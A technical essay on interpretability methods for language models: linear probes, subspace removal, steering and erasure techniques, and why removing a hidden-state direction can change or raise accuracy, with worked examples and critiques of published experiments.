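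The 0.6-point loss is also weak evidence that the model ignores the date, because there was little to remove, as with the low-variance direction in one of Jiang's models. The probe's directions held about 3% of the hidden state's length, less than the 4% held by random directions. INLP and LEACE aim to erase the information more fully, so their results are more informative, but the paper does not report whether a retrained probe could still find the dates in the duration questions afterwards.

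### Does the damaging subspace hold the dates?

One objection to using DAS as the standard of comparison here is that a search for the directions whose removal does the most damage will find damaging directions whether or not they encode dates or durations.

The paper describes the search's objective inconsistently. In the main text, the search minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer while the subspace is removed, which would find the directions that the model can best do without. In the list of notation, the search maximises it. The final values reported for subspaces of two, four and six dimensions are −71.1, −105.3 and −118.7. A negative log-likelihood can't be below zero, because it is minus the logarithm of a probability, so these values must have their sign reversed and the search must have maximised the negative log-likelihood.

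Emneby and colleagues gave DAS the target of making the model predict another person's decade of birth. This is more demanding than damaging the model's predictions, which a direction can do without carrying any specific information. To meet the target, a direction must carry information about the decade.

Removing the subspace seems to have done more than delete dates. A model missing only the dates should still answer with a number, though a wrong one, but none of Gemma's answers began with a number after the removal. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer also rose by 68.8, which corresponds to dividing its probability by about 10³⁰. Spreading probability evenly over Gemma 2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give a negative log-likelihood of only about 12.5, so the edited model put nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

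Removing the four directions one at a time raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.08 to 0.51 each, and these increases add up to 1.16. Removing all four at once had a much larger effect, which Fadnavis and colleagues take as evidence that the directions work as a unit. The larger effect could also mean that removing all four pushes the hidden state outside the range that later layers can process.

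The subspace may instead carry a signal about the form of the question. In a sample prompt, it accounted for about 5% of the hidden state's squared length at the names of months, but 11% at the final word, "is". The researchers also broke hidden states down into more interpretable components. The components that best matched the subspace responded to "is" in general, and more strongly outside duration questions than in them. A model without a signal that a number should come next would fail in the way Gemma did.

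Fadnavis and colleagues anticipate the charge that they found a general way to sabotage the model. They removed the subspace while the model handled other prompts:

- On 40 arithmetic and trivia prompts, the model's top prediction never changed. On 20 ordinary sentences, it stayed the same 85% of the time.
- On 160 further arithmetic and counting prompts, accuracy stayed at 100%.
- On 80 prompts about taking some items away from others, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%.

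They also report that the subspace's directions align with the names of months, that the search and the test used different questions, and that separate searches on two halves of the data found subspaces less than 15° apart.

This rules out the possibility that removing the subspace damages the model generally. It doesn't show that the subspace holds dates, because a search run only on duration questions would find something specific to those questions whether or not it held dates. A better test keeps the task and changes the wording. In an experiment that did this with date comparisons, removing the same subspace lowered accuracy from 36% to 0% with the original wording and from 17.5% to 8.5% with a different wording. The subspace matters for the task with both wordings, but a good part of its effect seems to depend on the wording.

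The removals also differed in size. The DAS subspace held about 19% of the hidden state's length, nearly five times as much as a random subspace, so the random control was weak. But size alone can't explain the result, because removing the directions of 50 date-related components took out 58% of the length and caused a drop of only 11.5 points.

The most direct test would be to replace the subspace's contents with those from a question about other dates and see whether the model gives the other question's answer. Fadnavis and colleagues come close to this in one experiment by pushing the contents towards those of a date about 180 days away. But they measure the result by finding which date's contents are now nearest within the subspace, not by checking the model's answers. Their experiments show that the model can do without the probe's directions but needs four others. It is still unknown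 what those four directions contain.

The same comparison was repeated on two smaller tasks with Gemma 2 2B. For single-digit addition, removing a DAS subspace lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%, and removing the probe's directions had no effect. For moving along a number line, removing the DAS subspace lowered accuracy from 20% to 0%, and removing the probe's directions raised accuracy by 6 points. The number-line task had only 60 prompts, so that rise is three or four more correct answers.

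### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues avoided an open-ended search for damage by dividing one probe's direction into parts and testing the parts separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active in a particular hidden state. Most fᵢ are zero. A direction together with its activity is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of word. The dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features. The rebuilt hidden states were close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

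The prompts told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly, answering "True" or "False". The probe was a truth direction from earlier research, which ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time. (The researchers rejected a logistic-regression probe because its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty setting.)

They ranked the features by |w·dᵢ|, the weight that the probe gives to feature i, and separately by the gradient of the model's output, meaning how much a small change in fᵢ would change the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features and the top-200 lists shared 22, far more than the 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance. Still, most of the features that the probe weights heavily are not the ones the output is most sensitive to.

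The features in both lists had the larger effect on behaviour. Removing 54 of the shared features produced the 27% flip rate mentioned earlier. Removing 16 flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the rates were closer, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Unlike Gemma's answers in the date experiment, every answer remained a valid "True" or "False".

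The researchers also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on the product fᵢ(w·dᵢ) and not on the weight alone. The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features removed each time.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to probe score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
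| Largest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features with the largest contributions flipped the most answers, although the researchers chose them without information about the model's output. These features flipped almost as many answers as projecting out the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%.

Removing a feature subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state. If the feature is rarely active, fᵢ is usually zero and removing it changes nothing, however large the probe's weight or the gradient. The experiment therefore gives less support to the idea that the probe had found information the model ignores. The probe direction is a driver, but the probe's weights alone don't show which parts of it matter.

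Those parts can also work against each other. Removing the 96 highest-ranked shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because removing the last 30 pushed answers back.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. Of the 90 answers that flipped, 86 went from "True" to "False". Accuracy here means agreement with the facts, but the prompt had told the model to disagree with them, so the fall is not simply a loss of ability. If anything, the edited model followed its instructions slightly better.

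Tiwari and colleagues studied one probe, at one layer of one model, so the proportions may not carry over to other cases.

### Removals that change behaviour as predicted

Some probe-like directions clearly pass the necessity test. When Jalal-Kamali removed the direction for clarifying questions from Llama 3.3 70B, replies that asked such questions fell by more than half in both halves of the data. The two halves contained different requests but produced very similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82, compared with about 0.01 for typical random directions in 8,192 dimensions.

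Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind language models' tendency to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects. They tested eight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, using trivia questions and four kinds of objection, such as plain doubt or an appeal to an expert.

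For each model, they took the questions on which it sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm. For each question, they subtracted the model's average hidden state before it held firm from its average before it gave in, then averaged the differences across questions. Comparing replies to the same question keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. They then measured the direction's AUROC on questions they had not used to compute it. AUROC is the probability that the direction ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance.

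Before collecting data, they set 0.70 as the lowest score that would count as usable. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached it, and all three larger ones did. They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models, on new questions:

| Model | AUROC | Gave in before removal | Change after removal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
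| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the highest-scoring direction reduced the rate by about a quarter, while removing the others had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior, but its statistical significance does not. The direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B scored well above probes trained on shuffled labels, yet they found no effect from removing it.

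The evidence for this rule is limited. The interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction may have had the same effect as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model. The result for Llama 3.1 8B excludes an effect of that size, but 13% of that model's replies got stuck in repetition, with or without the direction removed. Qwen2.5 14B, which scored 0.720, was the natural fourth case. The researchers' plan called for removing its direction too, but they postponed this because of the cost.

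It is also unclear what the effective direction contains. As a control for the intervention, the experiment used the weaker direction in the smaller model, not a random direction in the same model. The direction may also partly reflect what the user said, because each question came with only one wording of each kind of objection, so every comparison between giving in and holding firm also compared different objections.

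Removing the direction led Qwen2.5 7B to keep more of its correct answers. This doesn't establish that its overall accuracy rose, because the test covered only questions that it had first answered correctly. Without any removal, the model corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers when a user objected. It would lose some of those corrections if the removal made it less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

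### Steering and removal test different things

Adding a multiple of a direction v, often called steering, moves every hidden state by the same amount:

h' = h + αv

Removal moves each hidden state by a different amount. Let v have unit length and let μ be the average hidden state. Then removal can be written as two subtractions:

h' = h − (μ·v)v − [(h − μ)·v]v

The first subtraction is the same for every example, so it amounts to steering with α = −μ·v. The second deletes the differences between examples along v, which steering leaves intact. LEACE leaves the average hidden state unchanged, so it only deletes differences between examples.

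This helps explain why almost all the flips in the truth experiment went from "True" to "False". The pattern suggests that removing the features largely shifted the model's answers towards "False" across statements.

Liu (2026) found in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* that steering and removal gave different results. Llama 3.1 8B answered a set of medical exam questions ten times each. Liu classed a wrong answer as "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

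Liu then tried to correct the errors by steering, testing 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength on 1,273 questions. None noticeably changed accuracy, although a check with a refusal direction confirmed that the steering code worked. Erasing the overthinking direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average.

A null result from steering would suggest that the direction is only a readout, but the loss after erasure suggests that the model needs something along it. Liu explains both by entanglement. About 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a more general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, so erasing it also removes information that the model uses to answer. This fits the algebra, since steering keeps the differences between examples and LEACE deletes them. But steering every example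 along the more general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The random erasures may also have been too weak a comparison, since random directions usually hold little variance.

Pushing a model's activations the same way on every input is also unlikely to correct its answers. Such a push can make a model refuse more often, because refusing is the same change in behaviour each time. But correcting multiple-choice answers requires different changes, such as raising option A on one question and option C on another.

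Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with computer code in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of blanks and fill it in over several steps, working on many positions at once. Such a model could in principle use a sign that its program is wrong while it can still change the program.

Subtracting the average hidden state of programs that failed their tests from the average for programs that passed gives a direction that can be used to score new programs. Given a passing and a failing attempt at the same problem, it scored the passing one higher between 68% and 82% of the time across six models. It could also detect changes as small as replacing "<" with "<=", though less reliably, so it did not rely only on style. The model's own confidence was about as good a guide. In one comparison on DiffuCoder-7B,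 the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's confidence scored 0.838.

Miglani and colleagues then steered DiffuCoder along the direction while it wrote new programs:

| Intervention | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions of the same length | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Both pushes made the programs worse. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without a push, 14 when pushed towards passing, and 5 when pushed towards failing. The direction is a driver, since pushing along it changed the results much more than pushing along random directions did, but the researchers could not use it to improve the programs.

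A smaller push might have helped slightly. A parabola through the pass rates for the two pushes and the untouched model peaks at a quarter of the tested push towards passing, 0.6 points above the untouched rate. Three measurements can't establish the shape of the curve, but they suggest that pushing along this direction could have improved the pass rate only a little.

Miglani and colleagues offer the explanation that a verdict of "wrong" doesn't specify a repair. One failing program needs a different loop condition and another a different algorithm, but both have the same label. They also suggest that later layers may compensate for the edit. They only added the direction, so neither explanation shows what removing it would do.

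### What separates the cases

High decoding accuracy does not show that a direction controls behaviour. The date probe was among the most accurate, but removing its directions did almost nothing. The method used to compute a direction does not show this either. Jalal-Kamali used differences between averages, as did Aamir and Bin Adil, and the earlier comparisons of probing and steering favour this method. But Miglani and colleagues also used it and could not improve the model's programs, and removing a direction computed this way from Llama 3.1 8B had no visible effect.

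What the label describes is a better guide. The directions whose removal worked as predicted came from labels for whether the model was about to ask a clarifying question or give up a correct answer, both of which are things the model does. The date probe's label described the input, and a model can encode a property of the input without using it. The labels for code and medical answers described whether the output was right, which depends on the problem as well as the model, so no single change in behaviour corresponds to them. The truth probe's label also described the input, but the model had to answer "True" or "False", so its output depended closely on the labelled property.

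This explanation comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Jalal-Kamali and Aamir and Bin Adil removed their directions at every layer, so that later layers couldn't restore them. Fadnavis and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues edited only one layer. In the date experiment, that layer was near the very start of the network. Removing the date probe's directions at every layer might do more damage, and removing the direction for clarifying questions at only one layer might do less.

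## How removing a direction can raise accuracy

If removing a direction really raises accuracy, the later layers must have depended on it, because removing a direction they ignore changes nothing. The direction therefore can't have been only a readout, even if the rise is as small as BERT's after Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries.

Removing a direction can raise accuracy for several reasons. The model may misuse the property the probe detects, the direction may favour one answer on every example, the projection may move useful signal to where the model uses it, or the rise may be a coincidence. A rise alone therefore doesn't show that the property was doing harm. These explanations predict different results in follow-up experiments.

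### The margin after removal

The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix. Let u_c be the output vector of the correct answer, u_r that of its strongest rival, and b_c and b_r their offsets. The margin is

m = (u_c − u_r)·h + b_c − b_r

Substituting h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ for h gives the margin after removal:

m' = m − (h·ŵ)((u_c − u_r)·ŵ)

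The factor h·ŵ is how far this example's hidden state extends along the direction. The other factor is how much more each unit along the direction adds to the correct answer's logit than to the rival's. If the two have opposite signs, the direction was lowering the correct answer's logit relative to the rival's, so removing it increases the margin.

Suppose (u_c − u_r)·ŵ = −0.3. If an example has h·ŵ = 2 and a margin of −0.4, removing the direction changes the margin to −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, and the wrong answer becomes correct. If another example has the same two candidates but h·ŵ = −2 and a margin of 0.4, its margin becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model now gets it wrong.

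With more than two candidates, removing the direction can also make a different candidate score highest, so the calculation has to cover every candidate. An edit that multiplied every margin by the same positive number would change the model's confidence but none of its answers. If the edit is made at an earlier layer, the later layers respond to it non-linearly, so the only exact way to calculate its effect is to run the network.

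The change in accuracy depends only on how many answers cross zero in each direction:

change in accuracy = (answers repaired − answers broken) / number of examples

A small net change in accuracy can result from many answers changing in both directions. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features from Gemma-2-9B, 90 of 800 true-or-false answers flipped, and the number of correct answers fell by 58. Since a flipped true-or-false answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the removal must have made about 74 right answers wrong and corrected about 16 wrong ones.

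### The model uses the property badly

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the two answers are equally common. Let y be +1 when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The model says "yes" when its score s is positive, where

s = y + n + z

Here n is standard normal noise in the evidence, and z, also +1 or −1, is a property unrelated to the correct answer, such as whether the question is long.

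The model is right 98% of the time when z happens to agree with y and 50% of the time when they disagree and cancel, so its overall accuracy is 74%. Removing z leaves s = y + n, which gives the right answer 84% of the time. Some answers that were right because z agreed with y become wrong, but a larger number of wrong answers become right.

Removal can raise accuracy even when the property helps predict y. If z agreed with y 60% of the time, the model's accuracy would start at 79%, and removing z would raise it to 84% because the model gives z too much weight. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.2 instead would raise accuracy slightly more, to 85%. In this example, removal helps as long as z agrees with y less than about 71% of the time.

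Researchers can test this explanation by grouping the examples according to whether the property favours the correct answer. Removing the direction should raise accuracy where the property favours the wrong answer and lower it where the property favours the right one. They can also remove the direction gradually. If accuracy peaks partway, the model was relying too heavily on a useful property.

Text embeddings, vectors that represent whole documents, are a simple real example. Search and clustering compare all the coordinates, so everything the embedding encodes affects which documents count as similar, including information irrelevant to their content, such as their source. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) studied collections that mixed sources, such as tweets and congressional bills. Erasing information about the source improved clustering by content and did not reduce performance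 on a standard retrieval benchmark.

The gain doesn't always require complete erasure. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) compared erasure methods on six collections and ten embedding models. It found large gains in some cases where a classifier could still recover the unwanted attribute.

Reward models, which score a language model's responses, often give longer ones higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models scored correct answers to maths questions above incorrect ones as answer length varied. Its correction, probe nulling, closed the accuracy gaps caused by length without lowering baseline accuracy.

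However, length can be a legitimate reason to prefer a response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two other methods for reducing reward models' reliance on length. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy at predicting human preferences and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Whether reducing a model's use of a property helps depends on the examples as well as the model.

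### The direction holds a constant offset

Suppose z is +1 on every example, apart from variation too small to affect the answers. The score is then s = y + n + 1, so the model is biased towards "yes" on every question. It is right 98% of the time when the correct answer is "yes" and 50% of the time when it is "no", or 74% overall. Setting the component to zero raises accuracy to 84%.

The accuracies are the same as before, but the model is no longer misusing any property of the question. A probe could still find the direction from the small variation along it, and a researcher might then blame the property that the probe detects.

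Replacing the component with its mean, instead of zero, separates the two explanations:

h'' = h − ((h − μ)·ŵ)ŵ

Here μ is the average hidden state. This edit removes the differences between examples along ŵ and keeps the offset. In the offset case, accuracy stays at 74%. When z varies between +1 and −1, its mean is zero, so accuracy still rises to 84%. The reverse test subtracts only the average component, (μ·ŵ)ŵ, from every hidden state. If this reproduces the whole rise, the offset explains the rise.

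*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the same reason for using the mean when disabling parts of a network: replacing activations with their means removes information that varies across examples and keeps what is constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and repeats its main experiments with means. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting activations in image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means.

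Another option is resampling, which replaces the component with the one from another randomly chosen example. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares it with other replacement methods. In the example where z varies at random, resampling would leave accuracy at 74%, because another example's z is just as irrelevant as the original. If z tended to favour the wrong answer, resampling would raise accuracy. Resampling can therefore help distinguish a misleading property from one that only adds noise.

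Offsets are common in multiple-choice tests. *UniBias* (2024) found vectors and attention heads inside Llama 2 7B that favoured one option letter regardless of the correct answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimated models' preferences for letters from 5% of the questions and divided them out of the probabilities on the rest, which is the same as subtracting a constant from each letter's logit. This reduced the skew towards the favoured letters. Dividing out the same preferences with the letters shuffled increased the skew.

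Correcting such a preference can raise accuracy. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose option D for 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question again with the options in different orders, then taking a majority vote, reduced this to 20 and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. A projection that happened to remove the preference for D could have a similar effect, although this method did not edit any hidden states.

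Removing a constant offset can't explain every rise in accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes reward models whose score is r = w_r·h + b, where w_r is a fixed weight vector. The scores of two responses differ by w_r·(h₁ − h₂). A constant offset adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so removing it can't change which response scores higher.

### Projection moves signal between coordinates

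In the earlier example with hidden states (y + n, n), removing the probe direction subtracts y/2 from the first coordinate and adds it to the second, leaving (n + y/2, n + y/2).

Suppose that n is standard normal and the model uses only the second coordinate. Before the removal, that coordinate is n, which carries no information about y, so the model is right 50% of the time. After the removal, the coordinate is n + y/2, and the model is right 69% of the time. For a model that uses only the first coordinate, the removal lowers accuracy from 84% to 69%.

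The removal therefore improves one model by taking out the direction from which a probe can decode the correct answer perfectly. The model had no access to information about the answer until the projection introduced it, so that information could not have been harming the model before.

LEACE tests for this because it subtracts along the pattern instead of the filter. It turns the hidden state into (n, n), so the model that reads the second coordinate stays at 50%. The table compares the explanations using the same numbers, with accuracies in per cent.

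| Example | Original | Component set to zero | Component set to mean | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant property that varies | 74 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Constant offset | 74 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Signal moved, model reads second coordinate | 50 | 69 | 69 | 50 |
| Signal moved, model reads first coordinate | 84 | 69 | 69 | 50 |

If accuracy rises under both replacement by the mean and LEACE, that is good evidence that the model was using linear information about the property, or something that varies with it, in a way that lowered accuracy. A rise can have more than one cause, so its size under each method matters too.

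### Chance

Even a removal that has no systematic effect on accuracy will repair some answers and break others. To test whether a rise in accuracy is more than chance, researchers should compare the same examples before and after the removal and count only those whose answers became right or became wrong. If repairs and breaks are equally likely, the number of repairs follows the same distribution as the number of heads when a fair coin is tossed once for each counted example.

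Suppose a model answers 500 questions, and removing a direction corrects eight wrong answers but makes two right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by 1.2 points. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to two 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. If the removal corrected 56 answers and made 50 wrong, accuracy would rise by the same amount, but the evidence of an improvement would be much weaker.

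For larger counts, an approximate test divides the difference between repairs and breaks by their sum's square root. A result above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. In a test of 10,000 words, the rise in BERT's accuracy after phrase starts were erased would be significant only if about 110 words or fewer switched between right and wrong, in either direction.

Accuracy in *PageRecall* rose from 84% to 92% because four answers changed, all from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all four would go the same way one time in eight. On the development questions, two more answers changed, and both were also corrections. All six would go the same way by chance one time in 32, so the combined result is fairly good evidence, though neither set of questions is convincing alone.

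When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction from Llama 3.3 70B, the model asked two fewer clarifying questions in one half of the data. Four requests changed category, so the model must have stopped asking on three and started asking on one, which is an unremarkable split.

This paired test shows whether a particular edit raises accuracy. It doesn't show whether the gain is specific to the probe's direction, because many other edits might raise accuracy too. Testing this requires removing many random directions, one at a time, and counting how many removals raise accuracy at least as much. If k of M random removals do, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is (k + 1)/(M + 1). With 19 random removals, this estimate can't be lower than 5%.

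The random directions should also match the probe direction's variance, as Jiang's did to within 20%. If researchers tried several layers, strengths or properties and reported the best, they should give the random removals the same number of tries.

### Erasing what determines the answer

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, applied amnesic probing to a task where they knew what the correct answer depended on. A model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it in a single noun phrase. Two properties determine the answer:

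- the relation between the two phrases: whether the new one is more general, more specific or unrelated;
- the context, which determines the direction in which the inference works. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see an animal" implies "I didn't see a dog".

They tested five versions of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, all already trained to judge such sentence pairs on the general datasets MNLI or SNLI. Three had extra training on HELP, a dataset that targets this kind of reasoning. They used INLP to erase each property alone, both together, or the correct answer itself from the last hidden state, which feeds the classification head. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

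| Model | Original accuracy | Relation erased | Context erased | Both erased | Correct answer erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 79.8% | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 80.0–80.2% | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 57.2–57.4% | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 45.5–46.0% | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 49.0–50.7% | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

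Erasing the two properties hardly affected the models that did well on the task. The usual rule for amnesic probing implies that these models use neither property, though the two properties determine the answer. One of these models lost only 1.57 points even when the researchers erased the answer itself.

Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to dimensionality. INLP removes few directions when a property has only two or three classes, while the hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, which may hold the same information many times over. Removing a few random directions also had no effect on accuracy, so the random control couldn't help interpret a null result. They conclude that it is a mistake to infer from unchanged accuracy that a model doesn't use a property.

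Their conclusion is sound, but redundancy doesn't fully explain the results. INLP is supposed to continue until a new probe can't find more linear copies. In the RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and HELP, the accuracy of probes for the correct answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model still scored 78% from the same edited states. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classification layer as linear. If the whole head were linear, a probe could have come close to the model's accuracy by copying the head's weights. But RoBERTa's standard head has a non-linear layer before the final one, so the model may have used information that linear erasure doesn't remove.

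The two zeros for BERT occurred because INLP found almost nothing to erase. Probes for the correct answer started at only 47% and 42% accuracy, and their accuracy changed by less than half a point after INLP. These results are therefore not evidence about whether the answer matters.

The three large gains all occurred in models with low original accuracy, between 46% and 57%, which had more wrong answers to correct. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because they range from 7 to 14 points, while original accuracies for the same model differ by up to 1.7 points. Those differences make a gain such as 1.05 points hard to interpret.

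Bad use of a property may not explain why erasing the relation from the RoBERTa model trained only on MNLI raised accuracy by 8.99 points. The explanation is plausible because a model that noticed the relation but ignored the context would make systematic mistakes in negative sentences. But erasing both properties from the same model lowered accuracy by 2.27 points, even though erasing the context alone lowered it by only 0.43.

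The BERT models show the opposite pattern. In the one trained on SNLI and HELP, erasing each property separately changed accuracy by +0.28 and −2.35 points, but erasing both together raised it by 13.68. Erasing both also removes combinations of the two, so the effects need not add up. Still, it is hard to explain all these results by calling one of the properties harmful.

A change in how often the models gave each answer may better explain the gains in BERT. Two of the RoBERTa probes for the correct answer ended at about 58% accuracy. INLP stops when probes do no better than always guessing the most common class, so the more common answer probably accounted for about 58% of the examples. With both properties removed, the two BERT models scored 59.4% and 58.2%, roughly what they would have scored by always giving that answer.

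If so, the removal shifted the models towards the more common answer without improving their reasoning. Counting the answers before and after would test this, as would replacing the components with their means. The improved RoBERTa model reached 66.2%, so always giving one answer can't explain its result, although removing an offset could have contributed. Signal may also have moved between coordinates, since the erased properties are closely related to the answer. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would test that.

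### Keeping only the probe's directions

Because removing a few directions changed so little, Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they called mnestic probing. They kept the directions that INLP had found and deleted everything else. If ŵ₁ to ŵₙ are the orthogonal unit directions, the edited hidden state is

h' = (h·ŵ₁)ŵ₁ + … + (h·ŵₙ)ŵₙ

They added the directions in the order INLP had found them and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy rose sharply at once with directions for both properties together or for the correct answer, and nearly as fast with directions for the relation. With directions for the context, it didn't rise much faster than with other directions, so they drew no conclusion about whether the models needed that property.

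Keeping every direction restores the hidden state, so accuracy must return to its original level as more directions are kept. The useful measure is how quickly it returns compared with keeping random directions. Random directions gave erratic results. As few as three could match the original accuracy, while other random choices did far worse. A single random control can therefore be misleading, so it is better to use many.

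This is closer to a sufficiency test than a necessity test. It can show that the classification head can work from the probe's directions alone, but not that the head normally depends on them.

Keeping only a few directions can also raise accuracy above the original model's. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied how a language model's output layer develops during training. On a task of choosing a number greater than another, the model originally scored 53%, compared with 89% with only eight selected directions and 8% without them. On subject–verb agreement, the figures were 93%, 94% and 49%, so discarding the other directions made almost no difference. The largest increase, from 27% to 92% on factual questions, was measured on only 13 items.

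### A filter trained on correct answers

In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) report much larger rises in accuracy and attribute them to removing irrelevant information. They gave language models prompts without instructions or examples, such as a film review followed by "label:". The models could continue such a prompt in many plausible ways and rarely gave the expected answer, "positive" or "negative", so accuracy was close to zero.

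They then inserted a filter at one layer, which replaced the last token's hidden state h with

h' = hW_encW_dec

The first matrix, W_enc, reduces the hidden state to r numbers, and the second, W_dec, expands these into a vector of the original length. On Llama 3.2 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, a filter with r = 2 was enough to raise accuracy substantially. One trained filter reached 88% on the film reviews.

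Cho and colleagues trained the filter on correct answers while keeping the rest of the model frozen, so their result is very different from a rise in accuracy after removing a probe direction without further training. The filter can also read information from one direction and write it along another, unlike a projection, which can only delete part of the hidden state.

One of their experiments shows the difference. They took the filter trained to produce "positive" and "negative", retrained only W_dec to produce "A" and "B" instead, and reached 84% accuracy. Retraining only W_enc gave 0%. W_dec therefore helps choose the words of the answer. Part of the original rise must come from making the model answer in the expected form, since a model that always said "positive" would score about 50% on a balanced set of reviews. The rest requires information about the review, which the filter takes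 from the hidden state.

The benefit also depended on the task. Filters could reduce the loss below the unedited model's when the model had to name a person's profession, but no trained filter did so when it had to name a country's capital. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many people share a profession, so the model can discard what distinguishes them, whereas each capital corresponds to one country, so there is nothing to discard. But their set-up also prevented the last token from attending to earlier tokens after the filter. This could have made the model worse even if the filter left the hidden state unchanged, and it may have contributed to the failure on capitals.

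They give separate evidence that something similar happens when a prompt includes examples. They disabled the attention heads that concentrated the hidden states in the filter's subspace. With eight examples in the prompt, this lowered Llama 3.2 1B's average accuracy from 71% to 55%, while disabling random heads lowered it to 67%. This suggests that the heads help the model do the task, but they may also add useful information, so the result doesn't establish that the benefit comes from removal.

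### Removing language directions

The best recent example of projection alone raising accuracy comes from multilingual reasoning. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computed the average hidden state for each of 11 languages and found the directions along which these averages differed. It partly removed those directions in the middle layers, then strengthened them again in the upper layers so that the model would still reply in the right language.

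Removing the language component raised average accuracy on grade-school maths questions in all ten models Zhao and colleagues tested, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. On a test of common sense, Qwen 2.5 7B gained 5.9 points. Removing more of the component generally raised accuracy further, and amplifying it lowered accuracy. The researchers conclude that information about language interferes with reasoning, and describe what they removed as "language-specific noise".

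The gains are impressively consistent across ten models, but some are small. The unedited Qwen 2.5 3B scored 56.4% in one of the paper's experiments and 55.8% in another, a difference slightly larger than the smallest gain.

The way the edit's strength was chosen could also have inflated the gains. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) examined the code that Zhao and colleagues released and found that it selected the best-scoring strengths separately for each language. They caution that the released code may not be the exact version used for the published results.

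If the edit strength was selected and scored on the same questions, some gain would appear by chance. With 250 questions per language, an edit with no real effect that switched 20 answers between right and wrong would typically change the number correct by about 4.5, or 1.8 points. The best of ten independent edits like this would gain 2.8 points on average. Edits of similar strength would change many of the same answers, so the gain from selection would be smaller than that.

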